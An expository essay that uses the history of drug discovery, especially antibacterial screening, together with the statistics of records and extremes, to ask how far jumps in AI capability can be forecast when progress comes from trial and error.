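# Forecasting jumps in AI capability when progress comes from trial and error: lessons from drug discovery

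## Search, design and accident: what a forecaster has to predict

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what people will be able to make or do, and roughly when. It works best where engineers understand a mechanism, because they can list the remaining steps and estimate how long each will take. But much technology came from people trying many things, keeping what worked and sometimes learning why it worked only years later. Forecasters therefore have to ask whether anyone can predict when a capability will arrive if nobody designs it.

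Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, raised alarm because it was skilled at finding weaknesses in software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. For more than a century, drug researchers have faced the same difficulty in predicting what trial and error will produce, and they have left a far longer record of successes and failures. That record is evidence about search in general, but it does not measure AI, so any inference from medicines to language models needs a separate argument.

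### Four routes to something new

Empirical search means testing many candidates and keeping what works, without a theory that predicts which will. A cook who adjusts a sauce by tasting it is doing empirical search. Screening is a planned form of it that puts many candidates through the same test. For example, a gardener might sow twenty kinds of tomato in one bed and weigh each crop. Rational design starts from a known mechanism and works towards a candidate that should act on it. A locksmith, for example, can look up a lock's code and cut a key to match. Serendipity is finding something valuable that nobody was looking for. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, recounts how the chemist Constantin Fahlberg, who was studying the general properties of sugar in 1879, noticed that his sandwich tasted too sweet. He went back to the laboratory, tasted everything on his worktable and found saccharin.

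Fahlberg's discovery of saccharin was only partly luck. He had already made the compound by another method and had seen no reason to taste it. Horace Walpole, who coined the word serendipity in 1754, attributed such discoveries to both accidents and sagacity. Thompson and Copeland (2023), in *Serendipity in research and development*, take this to mean that an accident yields a discovery only when someone is prepared to recognise it.

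Many writers use the word more loosely. Yaqub's collection of supposedly serendipitous discoveries includes Salvarsan, the early syphilis drug that Paul Ehrlich reached with his 606th preparation. But Ehrlich was looking for a chemical that would kill germs selectively, so Salvarsan was a product of search. Charles Goodyear had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove, and he got the result he wanted by accident. A forecaster watching Goodyear would have known what to look for, while one watching Fahlberg would have had little reason to expect a sweetener, except perhaps that a sugar importer was paying for the research.

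Real projects mix these routes. *Step 1*, a page for patients from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), includes new insight into a disease, large numbers of tests on compounds, and unanticipated effects of existing treatments among the usual sources of new drugs. A single drug can draw on all of them. *Phenotypic Drug Discovery* (Vincent, Nueda and colleagues, 2022) traces the blood-cancer drug lenalidomide back to observations that an older drug, thalidomide, helped people with leprosy and had some activity against a bone-marrow cancer. Chemists improved on thalidomide to make lenalidomide, but researchers worked out what the new drug binds to, and how it works, only several years after its approval. Accident can also play a part in drugs that were designed for a specific target. Chemists built imatinib to block one abnormal protein in a type of leukaemia, but it also acts on several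 other proteins, and these unplanned effects probably account for part of its activity against other cancers.

### From compound to medicine, and from text to model

A modern drug project usually begins with a target, most often a protein, that researchers believe drives a disease. In the usual process, described in *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*, researchers then run an automated test on a large library of candidate compounds. A compound that shows the desired effect is called a hit. Hits tend to be weak and to act on other molecules as well, as *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies* explains, so chemists alter them until they have a lead, which is reasonably selective and often works at about a thousandth of the concentration. Laboratory and animal tests then check basic safety. The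 FDA's *Step 3* describes three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 gives the drug to 20 to 100 people for several months, mainly to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 gives it to up to several hundred patients for up to two years, and Phase 3 tests for a real benefit in 300 to 3,000 people over one to four years. The company then submits its data to the FDA, which approves or rejects the drug. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* estimates that the whole process, starting from the pre-clinical stage, takes at least 10 to 12 years and costs more than $2 billion.

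A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers start by training small models to compare data and methods before they commit to an expensive run. In pretraining, the program then works through an enormous body of text, guessing each fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of guesses, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragments more likely. Nobody specifies at this stage which skills should result. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, an automatic checker or a human judge scores the attempts, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers then test the model for useful and dangerous abilities, fit safeguards and decide who may use it. Test results can change the terms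 of release. When Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, had stronger cyber capabilities, it chose a wider safety margin for the filters that block hacking requests, and accepted that they would also block some harmless ones.

### Whether, when, how large and which

The question of when a capability will arrive covers several forecasts, and a forecaster may be able to make a useful prediction for one but not the others.

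1. Whether: will an advance of a stated kind come at all?
2. When will it come?
3. How large will it be, compared with what went before?
4. Which ability will it bring?

Forecasting whether something will happen is a separate problem from forecasting when. Yaqub notes that the astronomers Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky predicted pulsars, a kind of rapidly spinning star, three decades before anyone observed one. Confirmation had to wait for suitable instruments, and the people who eventually made the observation did not know of the prediction. A company with a drug in a Phase 3 trial is in nearly the opposite position. It knows which disease the drug should treat and can predict fairly closely when the result will come, but it does not know whether the drug will work.

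A forecast of which ability will emerge can be wrong even when everything else goes to plan. Pfizer was developing Viagra for angina, a form of chest pain, when trials showed poor results for angina and an unexpected effect on erectile dysfunction. Roy Plunkett discovered Teflon while looking for a non-toxic refrigerant. It was too expensive to use until the builders of the atomic bomb needed gaskets that could resist a corrosive gas, and non-stick pans came later still. Someone who had correctly forecast the date of Plunkett's discovery would still not have known what it would be used for.

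Some evidence suggests that accidental discoveries are less randomly timed than they seem. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries, about one in six of which had a reported serendipitous moment. It found that these serendipitous discoveries commonly came soon after a new tool. For example, an improved microscope revealed cells, and a discharge tube revealed X-rays. A forecaster who tracks new instruments may therefore have some idea of when a discovery is coming. This evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because a sample of major discoveries leaves out the new tools that led to none. It therefore cannot be used to estimate the chance that a particular tool will lead to one. Tracking instruments is also much less help in predicting what will be discovered.

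### What counts as a jump

Forecasts of how large an advance will be need a unit. A capability jump is a gain well above the earlier trend, and the most useful way to state it is as time: how many months ahead of the trend the gain arrived. The method comes from AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the worked example is a measure that had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 when someone last recorded it. Five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took five years, so the jump is 95 years. In general, if a measure rises from $y_0$ at time $t_0$ to $y_1$ at time $t_1$, and its earlier rate of progress was $r$, then

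$$\text{jump} = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0).$$

Suppose a score for AI ability has been rising by 1.5 points a month, and a model released four months after the last one scores 15 points higher. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken ten months, so the jump is six months. For a trend that grows by a constant percentage, the same calculation works on the logarithm of the measure.

Whether a change counts as a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. AI Impacts looked at the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 and found eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it used a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential one. When past data are scattered, a new point off the trend line is also weak evidence of a jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress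 investigation* therefore reserves "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend, and only 20 of the 88 jumps in the collection qualified.

Whether a new model seems like a large jump or a small improvement also depends on which model it is compared with. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but only modestly above Mythos Preview.

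A jump on one measure does not imply a jump on another. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per unit weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, on evidence it admits is weak. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, but US deaths from the disease, which had already been falling for decades, did not fall more than ten years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and syphilis* does not rule out an abrupt improvement in total costs, or in how well treatment worked for patients who were offered it, because both were too hard to evaluate.

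Jumps may be less common in measures that come closer to a technology's purpose. AI Impacts found at least one jump of ten years or more in 13 of 16 measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, but in only two of six measures that came closer to the product's purpose. These proportions deserve little weight, because the group deliberately picked trends likely to contain jumps and the second category is very small. The difference is still plausible, since one invention can suddenly multiply a physical property, while deaths from a disease also depend on diagnosis, price, supply and the treatments already available.

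A ten-year threshold is also too coarse for AI. AI Impacts examined chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump that large, but its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points to a jump in 2007 equal to a little over five years of progress. AI developers release new models every few months, so even half a year of progress can matter, which is the reason to measure jumps in months.

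### Where the counting starts

Three quantities can be used to compare one history of search with another. The hit rate is the share of tested candidates that pass a stated test. Anyone quoting a hit rate has to name the test, because a compound that works in a dish may do nothing for patients. A test's predictive validity is how closely its scores track worth in real use. The lag is the time between two stated events. Surprise frequency is the share of breakthroughs whose use or effect was not the one people were seeking. All three quantities depend on the starting point.

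The table below shows how much the hit rate for drugs depends on how far the candidates have already come in development. A hit means approval in every row. The pre-clinical figure is from *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*.

| Candidates counted from | Share that reach approval | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Initial library of compounds | 1–2 in 10,000 | *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* |
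| Pre-clinical research | under 1% | *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* |
| Start of Phase 1 | about 10% | *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* |

Sources disagree even about the last row. According to the FDA's guide, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25–30% from Phase 3, for a combined rate of 6–7%. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*, a trade-press article, reports a decline from 10.4% in 2014 to 6.7% roughly a decade later, so some of the disagreement may come from comparing different years. For language models the starting point is harder to establish, because outsiders see the models that companies release but very few of the small experiments they abandoned.

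The length of a lag also depends on where the count starts. According to Thompson and Copeland, scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, the biotechnology company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled their vaccine design on 15 January, human trials began 62 days later, and a British patient received the first dose of Pfizer's vaccine in early December. The lag is two months from design to first trial and about eleven months from genome to first dose. It is several decades if the count starts with the early laboratory work on messenger RNA, the molecule that both vaccines use. The same ambiguity applies to Mythos Preview, over a shorter period. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026 and published its system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, on 7 April, according to the online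 summary *Claude Mythos Preview*. An outsider who dated the model's abilities by the card would have been at least six weeks late.

How often surprises appear to happen depends on where the count stops as well as where it begins. Doctors were prescribing minoxidil for high blood pressure when they discovered that it also grew hair. Counting only the use for which a drug was first approved makes Viagra a surprise and minoxidil an ordinary success, while including later uses makes both surprises. The written record also introduces errors. Yaqub observes that scientific papers leave out dead ends, and that researchers may play down luck for fear of seeming less competent, which hides some accidents. Grant proposals can have the opposite effect, because applicants state the aim they think will win funding, and a result they privately hoped for is then recorded as unexpected.

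## The arithmetic of search: what can and cannot be predicted

Hit rates and lags describe past searches. The simplest way to use them to forecast the next find is to treat a search as a series of random draws. Few real searches are that random, but the assumption makes the calculation easy, and the result shows which forecasts are possible and which stay hard even for someone who knows the odds exactly.

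### Rare finds at a steady rate

Suppose one compound in 10,000 has a desired property, and a laboratory tests compounds at random. In 10,000 tests, it would find one on average. But its chance of finding at least one is only about 63%, because some laboratories would find two or three and others none. For a 95% chance, the laboratory would have to test about 30,000 compounds.

If the testing goes on at a steady pace, finds arrive at an average rate λ, which is the number of tests per year multiplied by the hit rate. The chance of at least one find within $t$ years is then

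$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

This is the Poisson model of rare events. It assumes that the rate of finds stays constant and that one find doesn't change the chance of another.

A laboratory that makes one find every two years on average (λ = 0.5) has a 39% chance of a find in the next year and a 92% chance within five years. Over 40 years it should expect 20 finds, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √20, or about 4.5, so a forecast of 11 to 29 finds would almost always be right. The date of the next find is harder to predict. There is a 5% chance that it comes within five weeks and a 5% chance that it takes more than six years. In this model, waiting does not narrow that range, and after three years without a find the average remaining wait is still two years.

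One year's drug approvals are rarely enough to tell luck from a change in the underlying rate. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025* lists 46 new drugs, against an average of 38 a year since 2007. If the rate were a steady 38 a year, the standard deviation would be about six, so 46 approvals in a single year would be unremarkable. But the FDA also describes the 2025 figure as similar to the average of the last five years. Five years at that level make roughly 230 approvals, compared with 190 at the steady rate. That gap is nearly three standard deviations for a five-year total, so the underlying rate has probably risen.

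For very rare finds, the rate is uncertain. Suppose people have searched for 30 years and found nothing. If the true rate were one find per decade, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding nothing in that time, so nobody can confidently rule that rate out. The chance of a find in the next ten years could be anywhere from close to zero to 63%.

### How often a record falls

In many searches only the best candidate matters, and a new one counts only if it beats everything before it. Imagine drawing candidates one at a time, each independently from the same pool. The latest of $n$ draws is as likely as any of the others to be the largest, so it is a record with probability $1/n$. The expected number of records in $n$ draws is therefore

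$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.577.$$

A thousand draws give about 7.5 records on average, and a million give about 14.4. These averages are the same for compounds, athletes or summer temperatures, whatever the distribution of their scores, provided that ties are negligible. The count is also fairly predictable. Krug's *Records in a changing world* derives a formula for its spread, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 for a thousand draws.

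Timing is much harder to predict than in the Poisson case. The chance that no record falls between draw $n$ and draw $m$ is $n/m$. After 1,000 draws, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 bring no record, a 10% chance that the next 9,000 bring none, and a 1% chance that the next 99,000 bring none. Very long waits are common enough to make the average wait for the next record infinite. Krug points out that, oddly, the average is finite when looking back from a late record, with the previous record coming, on average, about halfway through the search up to that point.

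Redner and Petersen, in *On the Role of Global Warming on the Statistics of Record-Breaking Temperatures*, checked the rule against daily temperatures in Philadelphia from 1874 to 1999. They treated each calendar day as its own series, comparing each 1 January, for example, only with earlier ones. After $t$ years, the rule predicts about 365/$t$ record highs a year, or 2.9 for the year 2000. The counts fluctuated but followed this decline. The climate warmed over the period, but too slowly compared with ordinary variation to measurably change the number of records.

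The decline stops if the search keeps growing. In Krug's account, the chance of a record this year equals this year's draws divided by all the draws so far. With constant effort, that fraction shrinks every year. If effort doubles each year, the latest year always contains about half of all the draws, so the chance of a record stays at about one half. Yang tested this explanation on Olympic records. He estimated that the population of potential contenders grew by about 8% between Games, which gives a record only about 7% of the time, far less often than athletes set them. Steady improvement in the athletes would also keep records coming at a constant rate. Regular records therefore suggest that the search is growing exponentially or that the candidates are getting better. A forecaster needs to know which, because a budget cut would end the first kind of progress but not necessarily the second.

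### How large the next record is

The size of records, unlike their frequency, depends heavily on the distribution of the candidates, especially its tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. The best of $n$ draws is usually near the level that one draw in $n$ would exceed. *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) uses this to derive how the best value grows with $n$.

Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), extreme values become rare so quickly that the best of $n$ draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of $n$. Under an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding a level falls by the same factor with every unit, so the best grows as the logarithm of $n$. A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. The chance of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail, and the best grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$. The table gives the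 expected best in each case. The units are standard deviations above the mean for the normal, multiples of the mean for the exponential, and multiples of the smallest possible value for the Pareto, so values can be compared only along a row.

| Distribution | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |
| Exponential | 5.19 | 7.49 | 9.79 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 17.7 | 56.1 | 177 |

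Under the normal distribution, each tenfold increase in searching improves the best result by less than the previous one did. Under the exponential, each increase adds the same amount, and under the Pareto, each roughly triples the best result.

Individual records behave in the same way. Starting from an average day, Redner and Petersen's calculation for a normal distribution gives typical gains of 0.80, 0.57, 0.46 and 0.39 standard deviations for the first four records. With an exponential tail the average gain never changes. For the Pareto, suppose the current best is $x$ and a new draw beats it. The chance that the new draw is at least $y$ times as good is

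$$\frac{(xy)^{-\alpha}}{x^{-\alpha}} = y^{-\alpha},$$

and the current best has dropped out of the formula. With α = 2, one record in four at least doubles the last one and one in a hundred multiplies it by ten or more. The average record doubles the previous best, but half of all records improve on it by less than 42%. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, proves that only the Pareto has this property of percentage gains that do not depend on how far the search has already come.

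The tail also determines whether forecasts of the best result improve as a search goes on. In Sabhapandit's results, the uncertainty about the best of $n$ shrinks with $n$ under the normal distribution, stays the same under the exponential, and grows in proportion to the best itself under the Pareto. But the tail is the part of a distribution that people have observed least. Philadelphia's early April highs included more extreme values than a normal curve would give, and Redner and Petersen could not tell from 126 years of data whether the tail was really heavier or a few hot days had made it look that way. A forecaster with only a short history of breakthroughs would find it even harder to tell.

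### Steady growth from random draws

Economists have used this arithmetic to explain how erratic inventions can add up to steady growth. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) addresses why industrial research employment had risen sharply over forty years while the number of patents and the rate of productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In Kortum's model, researchers draw production techniques at random from a fixed distribution, and a technique earns a patent only if it beats the best one known for that product. As the best technique improves, each patent takes more draws. Research effort that grows by a constant percentage therefore yields a constant flow of patents, for the same reason that each doubling of a search has the same chance of producing a new record.

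For productivity to grow steadily as well, each patent must bring the same average percentage gain, which requires a Pareto tail. If the total number of draws grows at a rate $g$, productivity grows at $g/\alpha$. If the stock of past research grows by 4% a year and α is 2, for example, productivity grows by 2% a year. Growth is smooth because Kortum's model spreads the draws over so many products that good and bad luck cancel out. An economist in this model can forecast national productivity with confidence, but the maker of a single product cannot predict when its next improvement will come or whether it will be large.

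Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, asked why the distribution of ideas should be Pareto. With an exponential tail, Kortum's growing research effort would raise the best technique by only a fixed amount each year, and percentage growth would fall towards zero. Jones instead treats ideas as combinations of older ideas, as they often are. If a recipe can include or leave out each of $N$ ingredients, there are $2^N$ recipes, which is about a thousand for ten ingredients and about a billion for thirty. The best of $2^N$ draws from an exponential distribution grows in proportion to $N$, because the expected maximum grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. If the number of ingredients that researchers have explored grows by a constant percentage, so does productivity. A normal distribution also gives steady growth, at half the rate. The result still depends on the tail, since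 with a lognormal distribution, whose tail is somewhat heavier than the exponential's, the growth rate rises without limit.

The two models predict different patent counts. Kortum's predicts a constant number a year, and US inventors did receive about 40,000 in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones's predicts exponential growth, because thin tails make each improvement small and the economy needs more and more of them. By 2019 US inventors were receiving 186,000 patents a year, out of 390,000 granted by the US patent office. Jones takes this as support for his combinatorial model, but concedes that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent. A separate count of breakthrough patents, identified by comparing their texts with those of earlier and later patents, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century but was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980, so it fits neither model well.

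One objection to Jones's model is that no one could evaluate $2^N$ recipes once $N$ is even moderately large. Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad combinations at a glance. When the economist Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Jones's reply is reasonable, but it assumes that searchers have some idea of what will work before they test it, which a model of blind draws leaves out.

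Both models produce a smooth curve, and for forecasting this matters more than which model is chosen. The first model adds up a steady number of improvements, some of them very large, while the second adds up a growing number of small ones. A forecaster who sees only the total can extend the curve but cannot infer from its smoothness how large the next improvement in any one product will be.

### When the test is imperfect

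So far, the searcher could see each candidate's true worth. A drug screen gives only a score, from a test on a protein, a dish of cells or a mouse, and the candidate with the highest score may not be the best medicine. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modeled this problem. Each candidate has a test score and a true worth, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The two are jointly normal, so a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud, densest in the middle. The correlation between them, ρ, is the test's predictive validity. At ρ = 0 the score is useless, and at ρ = 1 it ranks the candidates perfectly.

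In a jointly normal distribution, candidates with score $y$ have an average worth of $\rho y$. If a laboratory tests $n$ candidates and picks the top scorer, then

$$\text{expected worth of the winner} = \rho \times m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws, as in the first row of the table. With 1,000 candidates $m_n$ is 3.24, so a test with ρ = 0.5 gives a winner worth 1.62 on average, half of what a perfect test would have found. Raising ρ to 0.6 gives 1.94. Testing 10,000 candidates instead, with the old test, gives 1.93. A small improvement in the test is therefore worth as much as ten times the work. Raising ρ to 0.7 is worth about as much as testing 200,000 candidates with the original test.

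If the test is poor, screening more candidates helps very little. At ρ = 0.1, going from 1,000 candidates to 100,000 raises the winner's expected worth from 0.32 to 0.44. These figures are averages, and a single winner can differ widely from them. In the original example, with ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 candidates, the winner's true worth has a standard deviation of nearly 0.9, and about one time in thirty the winner is worse than an average candidate.

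Scannell and Bosley used a stricter measure, the share of chosen candidates that turn out to be real successes. They considered cases where one candidate in 100 could succeed and cases where one in 100,000 could. Over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in ρ, the correlation between test results and true worth, mattered more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates tested. They also looked at tests in series. Suppose that one candidate in ten is good enough to succeed and that each test passes the top tenth. A single test with ρ = 0.9 requires 14 candidates for every real success. Three successive tests that each correlate at 0.6 with true worth, and with one another, require 70, and a smaller share of the candidates they pass are good. Agreement between two tests is weak evidence that either is good, and adding a second test can even make the choices worse if it agrees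 closely with the first but poorly with true worth.

These results depend partly on assuming a normal distribution. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and usually got similar answers. A search does worst when the test's errors have a heavier tail than the candidates' true worth. The highest scores then come mainly from the largest errors, and testing more candidates eventually stops helping.

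Predictive validity is also very hard to measure. To estimate ρ properly, researchers would have to try a representative sample of candidates in people, including those that the test rejected. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues) points out that rejected candidates never reach the clinic, so nobody learns which of them would have worked. Telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of candidates, yet the article estimates that the difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters Phase 1. Companies can count the compounds they test every week, which may be one reason they have invested so much in testing more of them. Anyone forecasting a search's output therefore has good data on how many candidates it tests, but little more than informed opinion about ρ, which often matters more.

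### Where the assumptions break

Real draws are seldom independent. Chemists make families of related compounds, and the members of a family tend to succeed or fail together. If a library of 1,000 compounds consists of 50 families of 20 near-copies, screening it is closer to making 50 draws than 1,000, and the expected best result falls from 3.24 standard deviations above the mean to 2.25. Jones acknowledges the same problem for recipes that share ingredients, and expects the growth results to hold if the correlation falls quickly as recipes become less similar. A forecaster who counts tests can therefore greatly overestimate how much searching has taken place.

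But searchers can also learn from related candidates. *Superhuman science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) models innovators who use past successes and failures to map which combinations are likely to work. They rank the candidates, test the most promising first and stop when the expected gain no longer covers the cost of a test. The hit rate starts high and falls as they move down the list, so a forecast that projects the early rate forward will be too high. A better map raises the hit rate without extra testing, and the paper treats machine learning as one way to draw such maps. Kortum explained that he left out this kind of learning to keep his model simple, not because he thought it unimportant.

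A pool of candidates can also run out. If a laboratory has tested 9,000 compounds at random from a library of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that it has already found the best one. Scannell and Bosley argue that drug research has suffered more from a shortage of good tests than from a shortage of compounds. They say a test with high predictive validity soon leads to effective medicines and is then little needed. Research moves to diseases whose tests are poor, and those tests stay in use because they have not produced a cure. Scannell and Bosley offer this as a hypothesis about why the cost per new drug rose for decades. They prefer it to the common explanation that earlier researchers picked the low-hanging fruit, which they think risks circularity because people usually judge how hard the remaining drugs are to find by how hard finding drugs has become. In the later article, Scannell and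 colleagues cite the disappointing results of very large antibacterial screens as a clear case where testing more compounds did not make up for a worse test.

New tools can make a search easier. Researchers could not practically develop drugs that act directly on the hepatitis C virus until someone invented replicons, pieces of viral genetic material that copy themselves reliably inside cultured cells. Replicons let them screen compounds against the virus and improve the ones that worked.

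A new source of better candidates can change the odds just as abruptly. Suppose a search has reached the point where only one new draw in 10,000 beats the current best, and candidate quality is normally distributed. If a new method shifts the distribution upwards by one standard deviation, about one draw in 300 will beat that best. Records would suddenly come more than thirty times as often, with the same number of tests a year. A forecaster could not have predicted the date of that shift from the earlier draws.

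## Antibacterial drugs: screening that worked and then stopped working

For more than a century, researchers have searched for antibacterial drugs mostly by trial and error. They changed what they tested and how they tested it. The number of compounds they tested rose from hundreds to millions, but the yield of new drugs fell almost to zero.

### Dyes in mice and a mould on a plate

In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk, a physician at the German company Bayer, was testing dyes against streptococci, the bacteria behind scarlet fever and many fatal wound infections, both in culture and in infected mice. Scannell and colleagues recount that in 1932 a dye called KL-695 protected the mice although it did nothing in culture, because the body has to convert it into its active form. Domagk would have rejected it if he had tested only in culture. Further chemistry led to KL-730, which Bayer sold from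 1935 as Prontosil. Domagk had probably tested no more than several hundred dyes by then, so at least one candidate in several hundred became a useful medicine.

Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, discovered penicillin by accident in 1928, when he noticed bacteria dying around a mould that had contaminated one of his culture plates. But the mould made very little penicillin, which broke down when chemists tried to purify it, and Fleming came to use it mainly to keep unwanted bacteria out of his cultures. A decade later, a team at Oxford under Howard Florey took it up. They protected infected mice with it in 1940 and treated their first patients in 1941.

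Penicillin took about thirteen years to get from first observation to patients, while Prontosil was on sale three years after the first promising dye. The difference is partly because Domagk's test had already shown that his compound worked in a living animal, which nobody knew about penicillin until 1940.

### Soil microbes, and then the same soil microbes

Selman Waksman, a soil microbiologist at Rutgers University, turned Fleming's accidental discovery into a routine method. His laboratory grew soil bacteria alongside a test microbe and looked for a clear ring where the microbe had not grown. In 1943 this method produced streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis, and doctors were using it within about three years.

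Drug companies copied the method on a huge scale. *Antibiotic drug discovery* estimates that tens of millions of soil microorganisms were screened between 1940 and 1970, yielding erythromycin, tetracycline and vancomycin, among others. It attributes 90% of the antibiotics now in clinical use to microbes, while Jackson, Czaplewski and Piddock (2018), in *Discovery and development of new antibacterial drugs*, put the share of natural origin at around 75%. Soil gave medicine roughly ten major classes of antibiotic, so fewer than one in a million of the organisms screened led to a new class. The search was still very good, because each test was cheap and a clear ring meant that the substance worked on whole, living bacteria.

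The method faltered because it kept finding the same antibiotics. *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery* compares this to the coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards. Suppose soil microbes made 100 antibiotics, all equally common. On average, a laboratory would need about 69 finds to see 50 different ones and about 519 to see all of them, with the last alone taking 100. Real antibiotics are far from equally common, which makes the problem much worse. If one microbe in a hundred makes a certain antibiotic and one in ten million makes another, the laboratory will find the first about 100,000 times for each time it finds the second.

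By 1958 companies were investing in ways to weed out known compounds early. Finding one new antibacterial natural product today requires screening around ten million new bacterial species, by the same article's estimate.

Most finds that are not repeats are useless too. The National Research Council's *Challenges in Screening* (2014), a workshop summary, describes a search of 22,000 samples from marine sources by Karen Shaw and her colleagues. About 7% of the samples, or some 1,500, had antimicrobial activity. Four-fifths of those were general poisons, and further quick tests ruled out about half of the rest. That left around 150 to purify and identify, of which very few were worth developing.

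The slowdown did little harm for a long time because chemists kept improving the existing classes. Jackson and colleagues note that companies often aimed at conveniences such as once-a-day dosing. The last class to work against a broad range of bacteria, the quinolones, came from synthetic chemistry in the 1960s. But bacteria continued to evolve resistance, and by the 1990s companies needed new classes.

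### Three hundred genes and seventy screens

In 1995 scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium, and by 2004 they had sequenced more than 200 microbial genomes, according to *Antibiotic Discovery*. Silver (2023) writes in *Challenges in Novel Antibacterial Drug Discovery* that people in the field blamed the shortage of new compounds on having looked at too few targets and tested too few samples. Genomes could supply more targets, and robots could test more samples.

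GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) tried this more thoroughly than anyone had before. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007), written by GSK scientists, reports that the company evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 screening campaigns over seven years. The scientists wanted genes that many bacteria share, that humans lack and that a bacterium cannot live without. *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases* (Hopkins, Bickerton and colleagues, 2011) reports that 160 of the genes proved essential. For most of the campaigns, GSK then made the protein that a gene encodes and used robots to test the company's compounds against it.

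Some accounts give 67 screens instead of 70. *Towards new business models for R&D for novel antibiotics* (Gupta and colleagues, 2011) explains that 67 were automated screens of the new kind and three used whole bacterial cells. Each automated screen covered between 260,000 and 530,000 compounds, or roughly 17 to 36 million individual tests in total. Sixteen of the 70 campaigns gave hits and five gave leads. GSK's chemists optimised two of the leads, according to the National Research Council's summary, and none reached human trials.

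Other companies did no better. Vallance (2014), in *Addressing the challenges of antibacterial discovery and development*, lists 62 screens at Pfizer, some on enzymes and some on whole cells, which produced four leads. That is a success rate of 6.5%, compared with 7% at GSK and an industry average of 80% across all diseases. AstraZeneca ran 65 campaigns, after which getting compounds into bacteria was still a major obstacle, according to *ESKAPEing the labyrinth of antibacterial discovery* (Tommasi, Brown and colleagues, 2015). Scannell and colleagues cite a count of more than 125 screens by 34 companies, on 60 targets, that produced no credible development candidate.

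So et al. combined the success rates at every stage and estimated that one antibiotic with a new mechanism would take 2,066 automated screens, compared with 24 for a drug in other fields. At GSK's pace of ten screens a year, that would take about two centuries. The low rate of leads accounts for roughly an elevenfold disadvantage, but the total disadvantage is about 86-fold, so much of it arose later, when chemists tried to turn the few leads into drugs.

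### Getting into the bacterium and staying there

A molecule can reach an isolated enzyme in a laboratory dish without crossing a cell membrane. Gram-negative bacteria, one of the two large groups of bacteria, include *E. coli* and have a second membrane outside the cell wall. *Challenges of antibacterial drug discovery* (Reck, Jansen and Moser, 2019) describes this outer membrane as a molecular sieve. Greasy molecules cross it slowly, and many drugs get in only through narrow, water-friendly channels, which exclude molecules more than about three times the weight of aspirin. Pumps then push out much of what gets in. To reach a target deep inside the cell, a molecule must also cross the inner membrane, which very water-friendly molecules do badly. All five of GSK's leads worked only on the other group, Gram-positive bacteria, which have no outer membrane.

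The company libraries were also poorly suited to finding antibiotics. Chemists had built them mainly for human diseases, following rules of thumb for pills that the body absorbs well, and most antibiotics break those rules. *Antibacterial Discovery* calls it a "fatal assumption" that these collections contained antibiotic-like material. The assumption had some basis, since similar screens had produced drugs in other fields, including antivirals.

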